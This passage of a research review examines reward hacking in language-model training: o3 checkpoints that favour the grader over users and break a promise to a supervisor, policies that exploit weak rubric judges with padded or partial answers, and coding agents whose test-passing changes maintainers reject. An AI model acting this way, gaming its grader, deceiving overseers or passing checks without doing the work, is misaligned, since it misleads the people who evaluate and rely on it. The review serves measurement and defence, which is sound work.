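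A model that tries to satisfy its grader normally behaves the same as one that tries to satisfy its users, because the grader rewards what users want. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards double quotation marks in computer code and users prefer single ones. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks that mentioned neither preference and measured how much more often the first copy used double quotation marks than the second. A positive difference means that the model follows the grader over the users, and a negative one means the reverse.

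Telling the model only what the grader rewards would not work, because the model might infer that users want the same thing. Putting the information in the request may instead lead the model to recognise a test and adjust its answer.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), applies this method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, later checkpoints favored the grader more, whether the documents set it against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, the results changed comparatively little across checkpoints. The trend toward the grader was clear on some tests and mixed on others.

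Another experiment was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but it could finish its programming task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
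|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Both rates for the early checkpoint were well below its rate before it saw any documents. Reading about honesty seems to have made the model more honest whether or not the grader rewarded honesty, so the differences between rates are more informative than the individual rates. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

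To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models to favour the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the favoured party each time on short programming tasks, but on three other tests the model trained to favour users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. This training had made both models more responsive to the grader. The average difference rose from 33 to 86 points for one and from 2 to 15 for the other.

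The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. The researchers also had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results. But if the finding holds more widely, it creates a problem that better grading would not solve. An expert might correctly judge the late checkpoint honest in a test where it expected honesty to be rewarded, and the checkpoint might still break its promises elsewhere. This mainly threatens the fourth claim, that an improvement carries over to other work. Testing that claim would require observing the model when it expects different things to be rewarded, or expects no grading at all.

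### An audit before and after training

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), which used reinforcement learning to improve models' recall of facts. The models answered trivia questions with a single name or phrase, and a judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 or 0. Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions, rose from 30.2 to 46.4 per cent. Replacing the judge with a rule that rewarded only word-for-word matches raised the score to just 32.1 per cent.

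The same judge gave the rewards and the test scores, which would normally make the gain suspect. But Yang and colleagues also had people grade 100 answers from before training and 100 from after, drawn from two models and two sets of questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers people accepted | 56 | 64 |
| Answers the judge accepted | 45 | 59 |
| Good answers the judge rejected | 11 | 5 |
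| Bad answers the judge accepted | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement | 89% | 95% |

Yang and colleagues reason that if the models had learned to exploit the judge, agreement with people would have fallen. It rose, and the judge never accepted a bad answer. This is good evidence against the kind of deception that Liu and colleagues found, because that deception would have led the judge to accept bad answers.

The judge's measured sensitivity rose from 80 per cent (45 of 56) before training to 92 per cent (59 of 64) afterwards, so these results are not evidence that its sensitivity stayed constant. As a result, the judge counted 14 more accepted answers after training, while people counted only 8 more. Yang and colleagues suggest that trained models give more definite answers, which are easier to grade. That change is harmless in itself, but it inflates the measured gain.

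With only 100 answers at each stage, all of these estimates are imprecise. Measured agreement rose by 6 points, with a 95 per cent margin of about 7.5 points, so true agreement may not have changed at all. The same margin applies to the 6-point difference between the judge's gain and people's. The judge accepted no bad answers, but there were only 44 of them before training and 36 after. A judge that accepted 8 per cent of bad answers after training would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of accepting none of those 36.

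Even so, the audit is precise enough to support most of a 16-point gain. Correcting Llama's scores on Natural Questions for the error rates measured at each stage gives a gain of about 13 points, assuming these pooled rates apply to that model and those questions. If the judge also accepted 8 per cent of bad answers after training and none before, the gain would still be about 8 points.

The difference in task probably explains much of the contrast with Liu and colleagues' result. Their judges had to rate open-ended answers without knowing what a good answer would contain, and the policy's output could include arguments for its own quality. Yang and colleagues' judge only had to decide whether two short phrases meant the same thing. The questions have settled answers, and a name or phrase leaves little room for persuasion. The judge was therefore closer to a verifier that tolerates some differences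 in wording than to a judge of medical advice or creative writing. The result shows that a judge can stay reliable when a model is trained against it, but it does not show that a judge of a less well-defined quality would be as reliable.

The method of checking applies to other experiments better than the result does. Reading 100 outputs would have exposed the Llama policy that refused its users' requests, because the deception appeared throughout its outputs. Detecting a subtler change requires a much larger audit. If 36 per cent of a trained model's outputs are bad, a judge that begins to accept 8 per cent of the bad ones raises the measured success rate by about three percentage points. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a judge accepts fewer than 1 per cent of bad outputs, people would have to find about 300 bad outputs and see the judge reject them all. With 36 per cent of outputs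 bad, they would have to grade more than 800 to find that many.

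## Experiments that train a model against a written rubric

Developers hope that a rubric makes a judge harder to exploit, because the judge has to answer several narrow questions instead of forming one overall impression. Experiments only partly support this. Models trained with rubrics outscore models trained with overall grades, but a model can still gain reward without getting better. The judge may credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet (judge failure), or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important (rubric failure). A better judge reduces judge failure but can't fix an incomplete rubric.

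### From rubric to reward

Let w be a criterion's weight, negative for undesirable features, and let g be 1 if the judge finds the criterion true of the answer and 0 if not. In symbols, the reward formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use is:

reward = (sum of w·g over desirable features + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over undesirable features) ÷ sum of |w| over all criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example rubric for a question about a man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm. Three of the rubric's seven criteria are:

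| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains that the first dose is only a partial correction, to avoid complications | 4 |
| Does not mention the risks of correcting too quickly | −1 |

With only these three criteria, an answer that gives the right dose and nothing else scores (5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 10, or 0.5. An answer that recommends the full 780 but warns of the risks scores 0.1.

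Now suppose the first answer adds "proceed with caution", and the judge wrongly accepts this as the explanation of partial correction. The score rises to 0.9. If the policy's other answers to the question average 0.6, this mistake moves the answer from below average to above average, so the algorithm makes it more likely instead of less. Fan and Yoon (2026) also point out in *MetaRubric* that correcting a single false verdict can flip the sign of an answer's advantage.

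HealthBench uses a slightly different formula, which subtracts penalties from the points earned and divides the result by the positive points alone. The choice of formula doesn't affect training, because the advantage formula removes any constant shift or rescaling within a group of answers. But scores from studies that use different formulas are hard to compare. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same untrained model at 47 per cent with their own formula and 21 per cent with HealthBench's.

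### The case for rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini judged its answers against a rubric for each question, which other language models had written from a reference answer. The researchers also trained the same model with direct scores, for which the judge saw only the question and the answer and gave a grade from 1 to 10. The best rubric method achieved relative improvements over direct scoring of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA.

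The best method replaced the formula above with a single grade from 1 to 10, which the judge gave after reading the whole rubric. Adding up separate verdicts did less well, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as potentially brittle. The 31 per cent result therefore supports showing a judge the rubric, but not the weighted sum that most later studies use.

The rubrics also contained information from the reference answers, which the direct judge never saw. A smaller experiment that used training questions from HealthBench itself helps separate the effects.

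| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer but no rubric produced about two-thirds of the 12-point advantage over direct scoring. A rubric written without a reference answer did about as well, and combining the two did best.

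GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the main HealthBench results. The direct-scoring policy was trained with the same judge, so sharing a judge doesn't obviously favour rubrics, but HealthBench grades answers by rubric, and only some of the policies were trained for that kind of grading. The GPQA result is less open to these concerns because GPQA has an answer key. Together the results establish that rubrics gave a more useful reward than direct scores from the same judge, but not that physicians would prefer the resulting answers.

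Gunjal and colleagues also found that rubrics help small judges. They assembled 3,027 pairs of medical answers, each with one answer that clinicians had approved and a copy that OpenAI's o3 had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges gained most. Rubrics helped less consistently in training. Policies trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 26.7 per cent with rubrics and 22.0 without, but with a 14-billion-parameter judge the difference was only 0.1 points. The test of the judges also used flaws that o3 had planted rather than flaws that a policy had discovered by training against the judge.

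### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains against a cheap judge for a long time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Their reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 counted a criterion as met only if all three models agreed that it was.

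With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the two scores stayed close together. The widening gap with the weak judge suggests reward hacking. A constant gap would mean little, because the panel had to be unanimous and so was bound to be stricter than a single judge.

To measure this growth, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at "newly credited" criteria, which the training judge rejected at one checkpoint and accepted at the next, 25 steps later.

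exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

| Subject | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

According to the panel, nearly two-thirds of the policy's apparent gains were false by the end of the medical run with the weak judge. Mahmoud and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds because a credit counts as false only if every panel member rejects it.

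The training score was highest at or near the end of every run, which suggests that the policy was learning to satisfy the judge's errors. The judge's inconsistency alone would not push the score steadily upwards, because it removes credits as well as adding them. The rise in the rate would not be enough to show this, because the rate can also rise when real progress slows. If inconsistency produces false credits worth 5 points in every interval, and real new credits fall from 8 points to 3, the rate rises from 38 to 63 per cent without any change in the policy's behaviour.

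When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with larger policies, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel gave them higher scores, but the exploitation rate again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

The false credits fell into three types of similar size. The examples in this table are invented.

| Type of error | Share of 53,447 cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
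| Full credit for meeting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires a dose and the reason for it, and the answer gives only the dose |
| Treating something implied as if the answer stated it | 34.6% | The judge accepts "proceed with caution" as a warning about a particular risk |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The answer discusses the right treatment in general but not the specific point |

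The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. Stronger judges thus seem to make the same kinds of errors less often. Language models sorted the errors, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the similarity is a reason to suspect that the panel sometimes makes these errors too, which Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out.

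Fan and Yoon tested whether judges give credit for missing content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met the criterion while leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted general remarks and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1 and 95.0 per cent of cases, respectively. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but GPT-4o-mini's verdicts evidently depended only weakly on whether the required content was present.

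Agreement on a fixed set of answers gave little warning, as in the experiments with reasoning judges. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with medical experts, the weak judge scored 76 and the strong judge 80, about the same as the panel's members. The experts had graded answers by older GPT-4 models, so nobody knows how closely the panel agrees with experts on the trained policies' answers.

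As an outside check, Mahmoud and colleagues graded checkpoints from the medical runs on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using physicians' rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Training judge | Before training | Best checkpoint | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 21.4% | 29.3% (step 200) | 27.7% |
| Strong | 21.4% | 31.9% (step 350) | 31.6% |

After step 200, the weak-judge policy lost about a fifth of its gain while its training score kept rising. It still finished well above the original model, so comparing only the first and last scores would again have hidden the decline. Judge errors can also leave a policy worse than it started. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases, a policy that learned to praise its own answers fell from 42.8 to 36.1 on HealthBench.

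Two other groups have seen training scores and stronger judges' scores diverge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a reference. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult HealthBench conversations, the reference score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 per cent. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the reference score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Several of these researchers work at Scale AI, as Mahmoud and colleagues do. Fan and Yoon, who work elsewhere, found the same pattern with a different panel. They found it with both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, so the problem is not limited to one older judge.

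### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for rubric failure in the strong-judge medical run, where judge failure was relatively rare. They had the three-model panel compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when judging without it.

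The panel members also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely cause is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9 per cent depended on the absence of errors or other faults. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could be wrong or long-winded. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of criteria met by avoiding faults fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6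 per cent. Answers nearly tripled in length.

Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation rests on correlations. They did not train a policy on rubrics that give more weight to faults to see whether the decline disappeared. An earlier result suggests that a simple version of this remedy may not work. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the criteria for common mistakes from their rubrics, the trained model's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2 per cent. They suspect that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make.

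The ratings without a rubric are not neutral either. Mahmoud and colleagues told the graders to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The correctness scale also counted errors, with 7 for none and 1 for five or more. An answer three times as long will contain more errors even if the same proportion of its claims are true. Meeting more "contains something" criteria was associated with more incorrect claims, but not with a higher proportion of them. The trained model may therefore have become wordier without getting a larger proportion of its claims wrong. The number of errors may matter more than the proportion to a patient who acts on the advice, but choosing between them requires a judgment about what makes medical advice good, and no physicians or patients compared the answers.

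On HealthBench questions, the trained model's rubric score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 per cent, while its overall rating without a rubric fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41. Because HealthBench is itself a rubric, the HealthBench check is good evidence about judge failure but poor evidence about rubric failure. The same is true of the 31 per cent improvement that Gunjal and colleagues reported.

In practice the two kinds of failure overlap. In one of Fan and Yoon's examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after an operation, and a criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gives credit. This is judge failure if the criterion reads "asks for the patient's location", but if it reads "considers the patient's location", the judge has arguably applied it correctly and the wording is at fault.

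### The self-internalization gap

Tracking the exploitation rate takes three expensive judges at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. They reason that a policy that has learned what a rubric rewards will write similar answers whether or not it is given the rubric.

They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then worked out how probable those answers were under the policy, with the rubric in view and without it:

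self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

If a typical token has a probability of 0.6 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is ln 0.4 − ln 0.6, or about −0.41. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write as though it had seen the rubric.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two quantities that mostly rise during training will correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is more informative. In the weak-judge runs, the gap stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while nothing in the training judge's score indicated that training should stop. The gap could also close if the answers written with the rubric in view got worse, so Mahmoud and colleagues checked that they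 had not.

In that check, the panel gave the original model a score of 75 per cent when the model could see the medical rubric. In the weak-judge run, training never raised the score without the rubric above 38 per cent. The model could therefore do much of what the rubrics rewarded before training, and it mainly lacked knowledge of what they required. This makes it harder to claim that a gain in rubric score reflects a new ability.

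The gap is useful for deciding when to stop training, but it can't detect rubric failure because it measures how close a policy comes to its own rubric-guided answers. In the strong-judge medical run, the gap kept improving until the end, even though graders without the rubric preferred the original model.

### Attempts to repair the rubric

Several groups have tried to close loopholes before training starts. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a bad answer that earns full marks, and another revises the rubric to catch it. In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A judge using rubrics revised in up to seven such rounds picked the better of two answers 77.1 per cent of the time, compared with 74.0 per cent for the best existing method. Training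 with these rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method counts a loophole only if another model confirms that the answer is bad, so flaws that models tend to overlook will remain.

Others revise the rubric during training. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the policy seems to have exploited a criterion, a judge rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition, and any answer that breaks a prohibition gets a reward of zero. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, the rubric required "a script", and the policy returned a Python program. The judge then added a prohibition on programming scripts.

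With a fixed rubric, the policy's win rate against GPT-4.1's answers peaked around step 100 and then declined, whereas with CARE it rose throughout all 300 steps to 47 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro judged these comparisons without a rubric, so they are some evidence against both rubric failure and judge failure. The system needed reference answers to detect exploitation reliably. People agreed with 99.1 per cent of its decisions about exploitation when it had those answers and 67.1 per cent when it did not. The method therefore suits tasks where someone can supply a good answer in advance. The experiments covered instruction following and did not test medicine.

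A changing rubric also makes the training score hard to interpret. The score in CARE dipped around steps 100 and 200, and Li and colleagues attribute the dips partly to stricter criteria. A developer who changes the rubric during training needs a separate, fixed test even to show that scores have risen.

In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge scores each criterion on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. Their system also revises the criteria's wording and weights between stages of training. Compared with ordinary rubric training, it raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, by 6 to 20 points, and scores on HealthBench-Hard by about 2.5 to 3 points. Chen and colleagues describe two other approaches. DR Tulu adds negative criteria as it detects new exploits, and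 StitchCUDA combines the rubric with a reward for code that runs correctly, so that superficial compliance gets no reward.

The simplest repair leaves the rubric's wording unchanged. Yang, Guo and colleagues randomly drop 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick is rewarded every time. With half the criteria dropped, the reference judge's average score late in training was 30.1 per cent on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 28.2 without dropping, and 57.4 per cent on ResearchQA, compared with 50.4. The peak scores were much closer, so dropping criteria mainly slowed the later decline. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between the policy's answers scored 27.0 per cent on HealthBench-Hard, which was worse than no repair. This may be because it concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

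These gains are small enough for chance to matter. Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated a run in only one setting, a 4-billion-parameter model with half the medical criteria dropped, and the two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1 per cent. The score without dropout was 23.2, so there was a gain of three points in one run and no gain in the other. Mahmoud and colleagues had only one run per setting, and the final HealthBench scores of the policies trained with weak and strong judges differ by only 3.9 points. Their finding that exploitation grows under a weak judge is better supported, because it recurred in two subjects and with three sizes of policy.

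## Comparisons of automated tests with expert acceptance

Automated tests avoid some of the weaknesses of judges. They usually give the same result every time, and persuasive wording can't change it. But tests check only some of the qualities that matter, and software maintainers often reject changes that pass their project's tests. How much this harms training depends partly on whether the policy can learn to produce bad work that passes.

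### What a test suite checks

Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem starts from an issue, a report of a fault or a missing feature. A programmer later resolved the issue with a pull request, a proposed change that the project's maintainers review before merging it into the official code. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own change. The benchmark runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group failed before the programmer's fix and passed after it. Those in the second group passed before and after the fix, and are used to catch damage to other parts of the software. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

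Tests check only the behaviour that the people who wrote them thought of. If the tests for a function that sorts names use three English names, they don't show whether the function handles accented letters or an empty list. They also don't measure how readable the code is, whether it reuses what the project already contains, or how hard it will be to change next year. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) therefore treats passing the tests as a necessary first step in evaluating a change, but not as a complete evaluation.

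Tests can pass a bad change, usually because they check too little. These false acceptances lower specificity. Tests can also fail a good change, usually because they require some detail of the original fix that was not in the issue, and these false rejections lower sensitivity.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of SWE-bench Verified scores with maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the benchmark's issues. The changes came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a change. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave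 their main reason.

Reviewers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these. METR took that figure as the most that any model could expect, and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

adjusted acceptance = share of issues with an accepted change ÷ 0.68

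If the maintainers accept a model's changes for 34 per cent of issues, its adjusted score is 50 per cent. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human-written changes pass the tests.

On average, acceptance was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 per cent of issues and that maintainers accepted a change for about 23 per cent, or 34 per cent after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass the tests. The share calculated from these averages is about two-fifths with the adjustment (24 ÷ 58) and three-fifths without it.

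The adjustment is the Rogan-Gladen correction with the maintainers in place of the judge. It assumes that maintainers accept 68 per cent of good changes and no bad ones, and that these rates are the same for human and AI work. If they sometimes accept bad changes, the models' true success rate is lower than the adjusted figure. The 68 per cent comes from only 47 changes, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about 55 to 81 per cent, which would put the gap anywhere from 16 to 30 points. The gap is therefore real, but its size is less certain than METR's standard error of 2.7 points suggests.

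The maintainers gave three main reasons for turning down a change:

- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.
- The change broke other code.
- The core function was wrong, so that the change did not resolve the issue or contained bugs.

Better tests could have caught many faults of the last two kinds, but tests mostly can't detect poor quality. The mix of faults differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core-function faults among its passing changes. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's changes barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were only failures of quality, which is progress that an acceptance rate alone doesn't show.

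METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise it after a reviewer's comments, as human programmers usually do, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The maintainers reviewed the work without the automatic checks they normally rely on, and METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. They may also have recognised some of the old human-written changes.

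### Is the gap growing?

If test scores rise faster than acceptance, then some of the apparent progress is not progress by the maintainers' standard. METR estimated how many more points per year the test score gained than acceptance did:

| Comparison | Extra gain in test score (points per year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
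| Four models that were the best when released, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The main estimate is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. It shrinks when GPT-5 is excluded and changes sign for scikit-learn. METR calls it weak evidence, which seems right for a trend fitted to five data points.

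Even if proven, a widening gap could arise without any change in what a pass means. Suppose maintainers always accept half of the changes that pass. If a model's pass rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent, its acceptance rate rises from 20 to 30 per cent, and the gap grows from 20 to 30 percentage points. A fall in the share of passing changes that maintainers accept would be a better sign of trouble. The study also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from other differences between the models, because it compares released models rather than checkpoints from one training run. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and METR notes that later models may do better.

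### METR's earlier study

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an earlier and smaller study, found a starker result. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38 per cent of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 attempts, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each one, or 26 minutes for each of the four that had passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original programmers had taken on average.

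| Fault | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or wrong | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of quality | 64% | 50% |

Attempts that passed the tests tended to have a working core function, but they differed little from failing attempts in their other faults. Just four attempts passed, so this only hints that passing the tests is unrelated to those faults.

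A result of none out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 50 per cent, so it doesn't conflict with the later study. The two studies also used different standards. In 2025 a change without adequate tests of its own counted as unready, and all four passing attempts had that fault. In 2026 METR told the maintainers to overlook it. Both projects are large and have strict rules, and METR points out that agents may do better where the rules are looser.

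### When tests reject good work

In its main analysis, METR counted every change that failed the tests as unacceptable. As a check, maintainers looked at 31 failing changes for 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid change for only one issue.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) seems to contradict this. OpenAI had at least six software engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests enforced details of the original fix. For example, one problem asked for a diagram tool to read type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue, so working solutions that used a different name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked features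 that were missing from the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

The two results are closer than they look. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are more common among those. Its 59.4 per cent is 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. METR's one in 27 has a 95 per cent interval that reaches 19 per cent, and it measures how often a valid change actually failed, not how many problems had unfair tests. Many of the agents' failing changes may have been wrong anyway.

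False rejections become more serious when some models have already seen the answers. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. If 16 per cent of problems have such tests, a model that fixes every issue in its own way scores about 84 per cent, and one that has memorised the original fixes could score 100. The same tests therefore have higher sensitivity for the second model, so constancy fails. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro.

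In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The best scores on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the problems are broken. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 broken problems, and engineers identified 249 in a separate review. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one problem whose instructions asked for one space while the hidden test expected two.

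### When tests accept bad work

OpenAI's engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's problems was tests that check too little. The essay *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of 100 random problems, done with Claude's help, in which many problems had tests that barely checked the required function. One problem was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied an email address. The findings probably differ partly because OpenAI first filtered the problems using records of failed attempts, and lenient tests produce few failures.

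How often tests accept bad work also depends on how hard someone searches for bad work that passes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one audit it cites, an attacker searched for wrong changes that pass the tests, and found one for 18.4 per cent of the sampled SWE-bench Verified problems with a single attempt and 28.5 per cent with repeated attempts. These figures count the problems whose tests can accept a wrong change, not how often the tests accept one from an honest attempt.

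Adding tests to catch incorrect changes can also cause correct ones to be rejected. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 60 changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests but failed a stronger set, and 30 that passed both. Eight of the 60 were correct. Seven of these had failed over details such as a helper function's name or the text of a message, and the eighth had failed because the test itself was broken. Three of the 30 were wrong in ways that neither set of tests caught.

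*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) guarded against this when it strengthened the tests in SWE-Gym, a collection of training problems. It kept a new test only if the test rejected a known bad change and accepted both the original fix and every other passing change not known to be bad. The new tests caught 264 of 484 false acceptances. It left 81 problems unchanged, mostly because every passing change except the original fix was bad. Without a second good solution, it could not determine whether a new test required correct behaviour or merely a copy of the original. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a newer benchmark, screens its problems before use for over-specific tests, such as those that require the exact wording of an error message.

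Maintainers' decisions are an imperfect standard too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that coding agents had written to make software faster. Measurements showed that 18 achieved this, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Reviewers can tell whether code is clumsy by reading it, but measurements are better evidence of speed than a reviewer's approval.

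### Training with random errors

The effect of test errors on training is a separate question from their effect on a benchmark score. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and deliberately corrupted the rewards. In their main experiment, they gave each group of answers to a problem a fixed chance that all its test results would be reversed, with passes counted as failures and failures as passes. They then scored the trained models with the correct tests.

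| Share of groups reversed | Change in average test score |
|---|---|
| 5–20% | Less than 1 point lower |
| 25% | 1.4 points lower |
| 30% | 2.0 points lower |

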